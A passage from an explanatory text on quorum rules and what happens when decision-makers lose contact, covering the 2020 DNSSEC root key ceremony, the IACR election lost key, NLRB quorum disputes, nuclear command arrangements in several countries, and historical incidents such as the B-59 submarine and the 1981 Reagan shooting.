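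IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people for access to the equipment and the key. An administrator and a witness enter the safe room together. Two others each open one safe. Two people know each safe's combination, and either can open it. Then three of the site's seven crypto officers unlock boxes containing the smartcards that activate the signing device. The officers come from the internet's technical community and do not work for ICANN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) notes that they are under no contract to perform their duties.

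IANA aimed to keep the chance that enough people would conspire below one in a million, assuming that 5% of them are dishonest. If people become dishonest independently, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. If two people hold each of the other four posts, the chance that all four posts have at least one dishonest holder is about one in 11,000. Multiplying these gives about one in three million, which is within IANA's limit. The independence assumption would not hold if one government or employer could put pressure on several of these people.

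The same formula suggests that the ceremony should rarely lack enough officers. If each officer independently had a 90% chance of being able to attend, fewer than three would be available for about one in 5,700 ceremonies. But a single fault can block the ceremony however many officers are available. The Register (2020) reported that a malfunctioning safe had done so at the previous ceremony.

The ceremony planned for 23 April 2020 faced a larger common-cause failure. Officers live in different countries partly to make conspiracy harder, and the COVID-19 pandemic simultaneously stopped most of them from travelling. The ceremony could be postponed, but not indefinitely, because each root signature lasts only 21 days. Without a ceremony, checks of the signatures would have begun to fail in July 2020, and ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) warn that this would have caused widespread failures to look up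 internet addresses.

On 16 April the ICANN board approved a plan with four options, to try in order:

| Option | Who would hold the ceremony | When to move to the next option | Who decides to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The usual international group, in Virginia | The ceremony is unlikely to go ahead as scheduled | The head of IANA |
| B | Only people based in the US, in Virginia | It cannot take place by 8 May | ICANN's president |
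| C | People in the Los Angeles area, in California | It cannot take place by 19 June | ICANN's board |
| D | Nobody, and ICANN stops signing the root | – | – |

Option B would have failed if even one US-based officer had been absent, because only three of the seven officers for the Virginia site lived in the US. If each had a 90% chance of attending, all three would have come only 73% of the time. Option D would have required a hurried campaign to persuade network operators around the world to turn off their signature checks.

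ICANN chose Option C. Davies (2020), in *Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, wrote that four officers, one more than the three required, were sending their credentials to four stand-ins near Los Angeles. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the stand-ins were ICANN staff, and only seven people would be in the building. The officers would take part remotely. IANA's record of the event, *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), shows that the ceremony took place on the original date and produced signatures for three quarters instead of one. ICANN therefore didn't need another ceremony that year. It kept the extra signatures in secure storage until they were due.

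The signing device still required three smartcards, so the technical quorum was unchanged, but the device could not verify who presented them. The stand-ins all worked for ICANN, whereas the rules barred the officers from doing so. In principle, one employer could therefore have instructed everyone presenting a card. ICANN relied on an outside auditor, a public video stream and the remote officers to expose any misuse. These safeguards could detect misuse, but would have been less able to prevent it than three independent people in the room with the only usable cards.

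When Davies first described the plan in March, one reader of an operators' mailing list objected. The plan included drilling open the officers' boxes if they couldn't send their keys, and Myasoedov (2020) warned that using their credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. The board also accepted in its assessment that Option C might weaken trust. Sending the credentials with the officers' agreement partly answered the objection because each officer could refuse, whereas drilling would have bypassed them.

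ICANN also settled its fallback rule while it still had time. It noticed the risk in February, revised its written procedures on 6 April, and consulted the officers, the auditor and several technical groups before the board voted. Each step had a date and a named decision-maker, which made it harder for anyone to lower the requirement early for convenience. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) still requires three of seven officers, as well as emergency procedures in case too few are available.

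But ICANN had months to decide, its communications worked, and nobody had to guess why an officer was silent, so its success is weak evidence about how overseers would behave with ten minutes to act and reason to fear both choices. GitHub's and Cloudflare's engineers were under more time pressure, but no lives depended on their decisions either.

### An election nobody could decrypt

A lost key can disable a quorum permanently, whereas an absent officer may attend a later ceremony. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of people who study codes and encryption, held an online election using a voting system called Helios. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the results. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the society's explanation that requiring all three would prevent any two from conspiring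 to read individual votes or work out the result. One trustee then irretrievably lost his key, so nobody could count the votes even though they had arrived safely.

heise online's *WTF* observes that the society had apparently considered conspiracy a much greater danger than locking itself out. The figures show how much it was paying for that protection. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03% of the time. But if each trustee has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that enough of them could read the ballots rises from one in 8,000 under 3-of-3 to about one in 140 under 2-of-3. The society chose the second risk. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* reports that it decided to require two of three keys in future, and that the trustee resigned.

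The society immediately held the election again. This took time and caused some embarrassment, but it was possible because the voters could still vote. A company that locked its only copy of important records under a 3-of-3 rule could not recover them this way after losing a key.

Regular checks can reveal a lost key while enough others remain. Seven people hold parts of a backup key for the internet's root, and any five parts are enough to rebuild it. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their part, so the remaining holders can replace one or two missing parts before a third loss makes recovery impossible. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a single loss makes recovery impossible, so a check can only give useful warning before people start to depend on the key. If the IACR trustee lost his key before voting opened, a test decryption could have revealed the problem in time.

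### Boards without enough members

Boards can lose a quorum when seats fall vacant. The US National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which rules on disputes between employers, workers and unions, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The law also lets it delegate its powers to a group of at least three members, and two members are a quorum of that group.

In December 2007 the board had four members and knew that it would soon have only two. It delegated its powers to a group of three. One of them left within days, when his appointment expired, and the other two continued as a quorum of the group, deciding almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

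In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the two members lacked the authority to do so. The majority read the law as requiring the group to keep at least three members. Two could decide a case if the third was disqualified from it, but not if the third seat was empty. The dissenting justices thought the law allowed the arrangement and that its purpose was to keep the board working when short of members.

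While it still had a valid quorum, the board voted to let fewer people decide later, much as Ana, Ben and Chen could vote to shrink their group after losing contact with the other site. This method works among computers because every member follows the same program, but among people it also depends on what the written rule permits. The NLRB's members found out more than two years later that they had misread their rule. Their decisions were wrongful actions in the sense that they lacked the agreement the law required, although both members acted openly and in good faith. A company that wants a smaller group to take over in an emergency should therefore state whether the group keeps its authority if it loses another member.

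The NLRB lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Donald Trump dismissed one of its three remaining members. Apart from brief periods when court orders reinstated the dismissed member, the board could not decide cases for the rest of the year. Its regional offices continued to investigate complaints and run union elections under powers the board had delegated to them earlier. In the same month, Trump dismissed three of the four serving members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the effects of counterterrorism programmes on privacy. This left it with one member, though it also needs three for a quorum.

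The remaining members of both boards could still talk to each other, so better communications would not have helped. In each case, someone outside the board had the power to remove its quorum. The effect of doing so depends on what happens by default when the board is silent. Dismissing members blocks an action that needs the board's approval to begin, but allows one already under way to continue if the board's role is to object. In the five-person company, if stopping the AI service took three votes, an executive who could dismiss three overseers could keep it running without persuading any of them that it was safe.

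## Nuclear command: the written rules for lost contact

A board without a quorum can wait months for new members, but a president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to respond. The attack may also destroy the communication links needed to send orders. Several governments have therefore made rules for what commanders may do when they cannot reach their leader.

### One person decides and several carry out the order

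In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The president doesn't have to consult anyone and can go ahead even if every adviser objects. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* traces this sole authority to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. The Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

An order goes through four steps:

1. The president chooses an attack option, usually from a list in a briefcase that a military aide keeps close by.
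2. The president calls the Pentagon's command centre and reads a code from a card as proof of identity.
3. The centre sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the attack plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles.
4. The crews compare the message with a sealed card from their safe and launch if the codes match.

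Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can recall them.

The two-person rule covers the people who carry out a launch order. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes the authority to order a launch from the ability to perform one, and the rule splits only the ability between two people. When two officers turn their keys, they agree that the order is genuine, but they can't judge whether it is wise because they know almost nothing about why the president gave it.

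The codes that crews use to check a launch message do not prove that the president ordered the launch. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) explains that the Pentagon's command centre and its alternates hold all the codes in the message. Matching codes therefore show that the message came from a command centre, and the crews assume that the president ordered it.

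Members of the armed forces must refuse illegal orders, but a crew in an underground bunker can't tell whether a launch order is legal. Knight-Boyle concludes that this safeguard depends on senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. If a president demanded a strike when there was no crisis, these officers would have time to ask why. Blair is less confident in them because the Pentagon would normally send the order to the crews and Strategic Command at the same moment, so a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late.

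Lewis and Tertrais describe the conflict behind all these arrangements using the political scientist Peter Feaver's term, the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Violating the first requirement is a failure to act, and violating the second is a wrongful action. Measures that protect one requirement tend to weaken the other. Both requirements are met even when a president orders a launch because of a false alarm and the crews obey, so the dilemma leaves out this kind of wrongful action.

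### How missile crews vote

The Minuteman, the American land-based missile, has a voting system. Five launch centres share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and each centre has a crew of two. The two officers must turn their keys and switches together. As on the Titan II, the controls are too far apart for one officer to operate alone. The National Park Service's *ewo countdown* describes Delta One, a launch centre where the switches were 12 feet apart.

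A successful key turn sends one vote to missiles in the squadron, and a launch needs votes from two different crews, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. An airborne command post can supply the second vote. The system therefore combines a 2-of-2 rule inside each centre with a 2-of-5 rule among the centres.

Suppose each officer has a 0.9 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. A crew then has a 0.81 chance of voting, and the chance that at least two of the five crews vote is 0.994. If the Air Force required all five crews to vote, the chance would fall to 0.35. If an attack destroyed three centres, the crews in the other two would both have to vote, and the chance of that is 0.66. A single surviving centre would need the airborne post.

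The combination also affects how many officers it takes to stop a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten could refuse and the missiles would still launch, because two complete crews would remain. But four refusals would stop the launch if they came from four different centres and no aircraft supplied a vote.

Suppose each officer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to take part in an unauthorised launch. If these chances are independent, the chance that both members of a given crew are willing is one in a million, and the chance that two or more crews are willing is about one in 100 billion. However, two officers who spend their shifts together might talk each other into it, so the real risk could be much higher.

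One centre can also try to inhibit a launch, but Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that several centres together can override the attempt. A single crew therefore can't stop the squadron from launching, whether it wrongly blocks a valid order or rightly suspects a mistake.

Accounts differ on whether one crew can ever launch alone. Wiese quotes an officer who says, "One crew can't launch by themselves." Lewis and Tertrais, citing Blair, write that one crew can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances, though they don't specify which. Both statements could be true if the officer was describing normal operation.

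A timer is one way to build such an exception. A single vote would start a countdown, and the missiles would launch when it ended unless another centre sent an inhibit command. Silence from the other centres would count as consent, so the quorum would shrink from two crews to one when the countdown ended. The last surviving crew could then carry out a valid order.

It would also make safety depend on the links between centres. If each of the other four had an independent 1% chance of being unable to send the inhibit command, none of them could stop a disloyal crew one time in 100 million. If all four commands travelled along one cable with a 1% chance of failure, the crew would succeed about one time in 100, or more often if it could cut the cable.

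### Locks that need a code from outside

Early nuclear weapons had no coded locks, so anyone who held one could detonate it. President Harry Truman kept them in the custody of a civilian agency, and said in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Engineers later added locks that open only with a code; those on warheads are called permissive action links. A crew could ignore an authentication code that didn't match, but it couldn't get past a lock without the code.

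Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that the panel for unlocking Minuteman missiles was set to eight zeros until 1977. The lock did not restrain the crews, because they knew the code and their checklist told them to confirm the zeros were in place before turning the switch. From 1977, they had to enter a code that arrived with the launch order.

The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's evidence is strong. A technical manual from 1973 shows the panel set to zeros, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The 1978 manual adds that step. According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, the change would end each launch centre's "independent launch capability".

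The Air Force made the change partly to save money. It wanted fewer crews, who would work more often and take turns sleeping on duty. With one officer asleep, the two-person rule offered less protection, so Strategic Air Command took the code out of the room.

Before 1977, two Minuteman crews that had lost contact with all their superiors could still launch if they agreed to. After that, they needed a message from outside to unlock the missiles, so a broken link could block a launch as effectively as a refusal. The lock made an unauthorised launch much harder, but it also made it easier for an enemy to prevent a valid launch by destroying communications. The United States reduces the second risk by using several communication channels and aircraft that can relay the order or launch the missiles directly.

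The location of spare codes also matters, because a copy near the crews would restore some of their independence. Lewis and Tertrais write that sealed cards with unlocking codes are kept at Strategic Command and in the units. The Strategic Air Command history, which is more specific about Minuteman, says that the code was not in the launch centre.

American submarines were the last part of the force to get such locks, in about 1997. Until then, a crew that had lost contact could physically launch its missiles without a code from outside. British submarines don't have the locks. The UK Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that they were not relevant, because so many people on board have to act together to launch.

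### Authority given in advance

A president who expects to be unreachable can delegate authority beforehand, as some teams did in the war game. President Dwight Eisenhower began delegating authority in the 1950s, when the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no efficient way to send orders to its forces. At a meeting in February 1956, he asked his advisers to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack. He thought such a commander would use every weapon available.

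Knight-Boyle traces the policy through declassified documents, many of them published by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington. In April 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders authorise the use of nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they lacked the time or the means to consult the president.

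The exception for too little time gives commanders more discretion than the exception for having no way to reach the president. A commander who is short of time may decide not to wait for an answer even if the telephone works. That choice depends on an estimate, made under pressure, of how long the decision can wait.

Eisenhower took part in drafting the instructions because he worried about giving commanders too much freedom. His successor, John F. Kennedy, left them in place. In January 1961 Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who faced substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The lost-contact condition was supposed to limit delegation, but Bundy saw that it could also set off a war.

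Standing orders code-named Furtherance, in force from 1957 to 1968, contained an even more dangerous provision. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the orders required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. In October 1968, all the advisers at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended major changes. Under the revised orders, commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only, and further amendments removed automatic elements.

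The head of North American air defence held a narrower delegated authority until 1992. That officer had to try repeatedly to reach civilian leaders first, and could then use only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory or waters. A mistake would still have been terrible, but much less so than an all-out strike on two countries. The five-person company could limit its night operator similarly, for example by letting them pause the AI service but not delete it.

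According to Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, the United States gradually gave up advance delegation because "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning systems and communications also made it less necessary. Much about the policy remains secret. Lewis and Tertrais note that the law still allows a president to delegate the power.

### Letters of last resort and Perimeter

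Britain gives its submarine commanders instructions in advance. Since 1972 each prime minister has written four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Lewis and Tertrais list options that officials have offered prime ministers in the past:

- use the weapons;
- do not use them;
- make the most reasonable choice;
- place the submarine under the command of an ally.

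Only the third option leaves the decision to the commander. In the first two, the prime minister personally decides in advance what happens if contact is lost, and the fourth passes authority to another government. The list doesn't show which option any particular prime minister picked.

Britain's letters of last resort cover retaliation after contact is lost, which would be difficult if coded locks required the crew to receive a code from outside. A British crew can physically launch without one, so an enemy can't prevent retaliation just by killing the prime minister or cutting communications. But the letters can't reflect anything that happened after the prime minister wrote them. A commander who hears nothing must also judge whether the government has been destroyed or only the radio link has failed.

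Britain has other arrangements to make that situation less likely. The prime minister may secretly appoint up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, and the authority to order a launch passes to them in a fixed order. During the Cold War, the Royal Air Force's Strike Command had standing authority to retaliate if a nuclear attack had taken place and neither the prime minister nor any deputy could be found. An official 1983 paper describes this delegation.

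There is less agreement on whether the prime minister normally needs anyone's consent. One historian suggested that the head of the armed forces had to add a separate set of codes. Former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that this was wrong.

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for the same problem, and Lewis and Tertrais describe it as Russia's last resort. It can send a launch order only under three conditions:

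- the leadership or the General Staff has switched the system on;
- nuclear explosions on Russian territory have been confirmed;
- all contact with the political and military leadership has been lost.

Officers on duty can then launch rockets that transmit the order to the nuclear forces. The United States had a technically similar system of communication rockets until 1991.

People often confuse Perimeter with the "Dead Hand", a fully automatic system that would retaliate without any human decision. Lewis and Tertrais say that Soviet planners considered this idea in the 1980s but never carried it out, and that Perimeter keeps a person in the loop. They rely on two books about Russian command and control, so these details are less certain than those of Eisenhower's delegation, which declassified orders record.

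Requiring evidence of explosions makes Perimeter much safer than a rule that depends on silence alone. In the earlier illustration, an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any day, and a silent line meant only a 0.9% chance that one had happened. If sensors detected 90% of attacks and gave a false alarm one day in 100,000, about 81 attacks would both silence the line and trigger the sensors over ten million days. Independent faults would produce the same combination about once in 100 million days. When both signals appeared together, the chance of an attack would be over 99.8%.

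That figure holds only if the faults are independent. If one in 1,000 ordinary silences came from something that also set off the sensors, there would be about ten false combinations in ten million days, and the probability would fall to 89%. A single power failure or software error could cause both the silence and the false sensor alarm. The leadership can reduce the risk by leaving Perimeter off in peacetime, but must then switch it on before an attack cuts the link.

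### Group decisions in other countries

Several other governments appear to involve more than one person in the decision itself. There is little public evidence, and some of the rules may work differently in practice. The table shows the arrangements in seven countries as outside experts understood them in 2019.

| Country | Who decides | If the leader is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | Secret deputies, then letters to submarine commanders |
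| France | President, whose chief military aide authenticates the order | President of the Senate, plus secret emergency arrangements |
| Russia | President, defence minister and chief of the General Staff, in an unclear combination | Prime minister as acting president, and Perimeter |
| China | Central Military Commission, probably its chairman alone | No known procedure |
| India | Prime minister, as head of a political council | An alternate command authority |
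| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and officers, by consensus or else by majority | A line of successors, with no military officer before seventh place |
| Israel | Prime minister and probably the defence minister | An acting prime minister |

*NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) reports that three Russian officials each carry a device for authorising a nuclear strike and that at least two of them must do so. It isn't clear whether the president must be one of the two. If each official is independently reachable 90% of the time, at least two of the three are available with probability 0.972. If the president must be one of them, the probability drops to 0.891. The stricter rule fails more often, but it prevents two subordinates from starting a nuclear war without the president.

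A rule can also require several offices to agree and still leave the decision to one person. As Wellerstein understands the Chinese system, the heads of two committees must agree, but the same man heads both. He argues that no country should let one person hold two posts that are meant to check each other. Israel seems to have dealt with this problem. When its prime minister is also defence minister, as has often happened, another minister apparently takes the second role. The five-person company would need a similar rule if Ana temporarily took over Ben's job.

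Pakistan's committee comes closest to an ordinary quorum, but it decides by majority vote when it cannot reach consensus. A majority could therefore overrule some civilian members, who would each have a veto if consensus were required. Lewis and Tertrais suggest that the military would in practice control the decision.

### Requiring more people to agree to a launch

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority* (2019) proposes requiring two other senior officials to approve an American launch. It recommends choosing them from the president's legal successors, so the first two would usually be the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Each would answer yes or no to the president's chosen plan. Either could refuse because the order was illegal or unwise, or because the president seemed mentally unfit. The rule would cover first use, retaliation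 and a launch in response to a warning.

A common objection to requiring a second signature, shared by Knight-Boyle, is that a defence secretary might not restrain the president who appointed them. Choosing the vice president, the Speaker or the Senate's president pro tempore answers this objection, because the president can't dismiss them. These officials are also next in line for the presidency, so under existing law they could already come to hold launch authority.

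Knight-Boyle's other practical objection is that the second official may be dead or out of reach, or may disagree, leaving the country unable to respond to an attack. Wellerstein describes a related concern, that an enemy could exploit the rule by eliminating one of the people whose consent it requires.

The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the Federal Emergency Management Agency already tracks the president's successors and can contact them quickly. If the agency couldn't reach both officials after a nuclear attack, the president could act with one of them or, if necessary, alone. Wellerstein notes that a rule that requires fewer officials when some can't be reached may remove an enemy's incentive to kill them.

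Officials may not answer in time even when their locations are known. Blair reports that during exercises and real missile alerts in the decade before 2018, emergency calls often failed to reach the president's main advisers soon enough. Sometimes none of them joined, leaving only the president and the head of Strategic Command. The officials in the proposal are mostly different people with their own tracking system, so they might do better. But they would face the same deadline, which Blair puts at six minutes or less in some situations.

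Suppose each of the two officials has an independent 90% chance of answering before the deadline. Both would answer 81% of the time, one 18% of the time and neither 1% of the time. If a single fault also had a 5% chance of cutting off both, the president would be left to decide alone about 6% of the time. Letting any two of the three elected successors approve would raise the chance of reaching two from 81% to 97%, before allowing for shared faults. However, it would let the president avoid whichever official seemed most likely to refuse.

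The wording of the fallback is crucial. Wellerstein summarises the proposal as returning to one-person control if the officials can't be reached in a reasonable time during a crisis. Under that version, a false alarm could remove the check just when the president most needed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' own text applies the fallback after a nuclear attack. If that means a confirmed explosion, the president could never act on a warning alone without both officials. But the president might then be unable to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them.

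A fallback also gives a president who expects a refusal a reason to call the officials too late, or to say that they had not answered. It would be safer for officers at the command centre to make the calls and record each response. The number of approvals required should fall only when an official can't be reached, not when one refuses, because otherwise the officials would have no veto.

Other proposals restrict first use but not retaliation. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve a first strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that, unless the country was under attack, the defence secretary should confirm that an order came from the president and the attorney general should confirm that it was legal. These rules avoid most of the problem of lost contact, since a first strike can usually wait. But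 officials might disagree about whether an attack had begun, and a false warning would look like a real attack.

The size of the group also matters. Wellerstein suggests that a small group is easier to assemble but may be more prone to groupthink, while members of a large group may each leave responsibility to the others. He recommends testing such claims against research on how groups decide. The experiments on networks of voters give some support to the concern about groupthink, because a few well-connected people could get everyone else to adopt their choice.

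Some critics fear that a second signature would make the threat of retaliation less believable, but Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries take countries with more collective systems less seriously. Whether the US Constitution allows such a requirement is harder to settle. Knight-Boyle thinks a veto over the president's command of the armed forces probably wouldn't survive in court. Wellerstein considers the question open, because the Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress and doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

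American officials have sometimes tried to create a second signature informally. In 1974, defence secretary James Schlesinger was worried about President Richard Nixon's behaviour and told military officers to check any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state. He had no legal power to require this. Wellerstein asks people who believe the military would stop a reckless order, "why not formalize it?" An informal veto leaves everyone unsure whose agreement counts, and officers would have only a few minutes to work that out.

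Blair wants to allow more time. He would eliminate land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, and end the option of launching on warning. The country would then rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. With hours available, the command centre could find both officials or, if they had died, their successors. Someone with authority would still have to survive the attack and have a working link to the submarines, so Blair also wants to protect the command system and move the president quickly to a safe command post.

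## Nuclear command: incidents in which contact was lost

On at least five occasions between 1961 and 2010, people in the American or Soviet chain of command lost contact with someone they depended on and had to decide what the silence meant. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon, for reasons that differ from case to case. Some of the cases are much better documented than others.

### The warning lines of 1961

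Before dawn one morning in late 1961, lights on a board at Strategic Air Command's underground headquarters in Omaha showed a problem with the radar stations that watched the Arctic for missiles. Officers tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) described the alarm in a Washington newspaper a few months later.

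General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, had to decide whether the Soviet Union had attacked or the lines had failed, and both seemed unlikely. The radars were a logical first target, and missiles could land within 15 minutes of crossing the Arctic. The lines also had several backup circuits, which in theory made it impossible to lose contact with the radars and Colorado Springs at the same time. But American intelligence had seen no Soviet preparations for an attack, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height. It also judged that the Soviet Union had only enough missiles and bombers to damage the United States, and that an attack would ensure the Soviet Union's own destruction.

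Power sent the alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to the runways but didn't order them to take off, while his staff looked for a fault. The lines came back after just over four minutes, and it was soon clear that nobody had attacked. The bombers kept moving as a precaution, and twelve and a half minutes after the order, half the command's bomber force was ready to take off.

The backup circuits all ran through one point, and the fault occurred there. A blog post, Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), dates the incident to 24 November, places the fault at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road, near Colorado Springs, and attributes it to a telephone technician's error. Fryklund's Pentagon sources called it a design mistake. Both could be right, since a technician's error could cut every line only if the design put them all in one place. As in the earlier calculation of silent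 lines, the second dead line added almost no evidence of an attack, but Power didn't know that.

The same blog post says that Strategic Air Command also used short-wave radio to establish that there had been no attack. If it did, that one separate channel was more useful than all the duplicate circuits.

Even if Power had sent the bombers up, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. Fryklund writes that leaders would have had at least two hours to check the alarm before sending that order. Turning back by default protected against a wrongful attack, but an enemy who blocked the order could have stopped a valid attack.

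President Eisenhower's secret advance delegation of authority to certain commanders was still in force, so the president's decision was a less certain safeguard than Fryklund's article suggested. His readers could not have known this. His Pentagon sources wanted to show that the safeguards worked, and they withheld the exact cause of the incident. Their admission of a design mistake is more convincing than their assurance that later checks would have stopped any error.

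### B-59 and the three-officer story

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. According to the newspaper Peace News, the submarine had been out of contact since diving on 25 October. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board. Arkhipov recalled in a 1997 talk (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*) that the crews followed events through snatches of American public radio. They learned how close war had been only when they got home, where an admiral told them he had not expected them to return alive.

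The Americans dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface, and had sent Moscow a description of the signal. Peace News writes that the description reached B-59 before it dived, but the National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders said they never received it. Some American sailors, who resented having only practice charges, made the signal harder to recognise by packing hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes. The tubes fell apart underwater, and the grenades exploded beside the hull.

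In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio interception team, describes about four hours of explosions, with temperatures of at least 45°C and men fainting from bad air. Savitsky, furious and unable to reach the General Staff, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready and shouted, "Maybe the war has already started up there". He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

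Arkhipov placed the greatest danger after the submarine surfaced, when an American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and began firing. If Savitsky had dived at once, Arkhipov said, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or past it. But Savitsky was too dazzled to give any order, and when he could see again, it was clear that the shots were passing alongside. Arkhipov did not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo or any part he himself had played.

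Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave a third version in a 2012 interview. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said that Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller with his equipment was blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called the captain back. In this account, the order never reached the torpedo officer.

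Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, gives the recollection of Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59. In his version, Savitsky climbed down the ladder and ordered the torpedo prepared for firing at the destroyer *Cony*, and the signaller got stuck behind him. The *Cony* was flashing an apology for the aircraft's behaviour. Arkhipov read the message and shouted down to stop the preparations.

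These accounts support the claim that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo, but they disagree about when this happened and how far the order got. Ketov was not on B-59, and neither Orlov nor Leonenko witnessed the exchange on the bridge. Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference. The brigade's draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention the incident.

National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the popular version, in which a captain could fire only if all three senior officers agreed, but warns that the details are controversial. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) goes further, saying that Arkhipov voted "nay".

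Neither the recollections above nor the known instructions describe a vote. In Orlov's account, three officers discussed what to do and Savitsky decided. The captains had oral orders to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. These orders delegated the decision in advance to one person, the captain.

The best support for a three-officer rule comes from Svetlana Savranskaya, who interviewed Ketov and translated many of the documents. In a press report on the National Security Archive website, she said that two other officers would have had to confirm any order from Savitsky. She may be right, but the rule wouldn't show that anyone used it to refuse an order. Arkhipov more likely persuaded a frightened colleague, or noticed a flashing light in time, than cast a veto.

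Soviet nuclear weapons of the time had no coded locks, and naval crews had custody of their nuclear torpedoes at sea (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). If Savitsky had insisted on firing one, only his own crew could have stopped him.

### Who was in charge on 30 March 1981

At about 2:30 p.m. on 30 March 1981, a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Surgeons were soon operating on the president, and Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas. Senior officials gathered in the White House Situation Room, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put a tape recorder on the table. The Hoover Institution (2001) published extracts he selected from the recording.

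Hot Air's *The true story of the "nuclear football"* (2014) recounts that the military aide with the briefcase of nuclear options lost touch with Reagan in the confusion after he was shot in 1981. A popular story that FBI agents also took the president's authentication card with his clothes is harder to confirm. The Reagan Library lists memos by two military aides about their actions that day, but has released them only in part.

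Losing the card made little immediate difference, because Reagan couldn't have used it under anaesthetic. The more serious problem was that nobody else clearly had his authority. Bush had his own aide and briefcase, but his aircraft had no secure voice link. The ordinary line was so bad that Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, had to shout to tell him to turn around. Bush landed near Washington at 6:30 p.m. and reached the White House half an hour later.

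The White House counsel was preparing papers that would let Reagan transfer power temporarily, but Reagan had to sign them, and Allen reminded the others in the room that the president was unconscious. The US Constitution also allows the vice president and a majority of the cabinet to declare a president unable to serve. This is also a quorum rule, but it requires the vice president, who was on the aircraft.

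Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor, telephoned from the hospital and said that command authority rested with the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, until Bush arrived. But Haig told colleagues that "the helm is right here", and told reporters that he was in control at the White House and that the secretary of state came third in line under the Constitution, although three people were ahead of him. When Weinberger later said that he held the command authority, Haig told him to read the Constitution. The dispute was partly over different things, because Weinberger was talking about military command and Haig about succession to the presidency.

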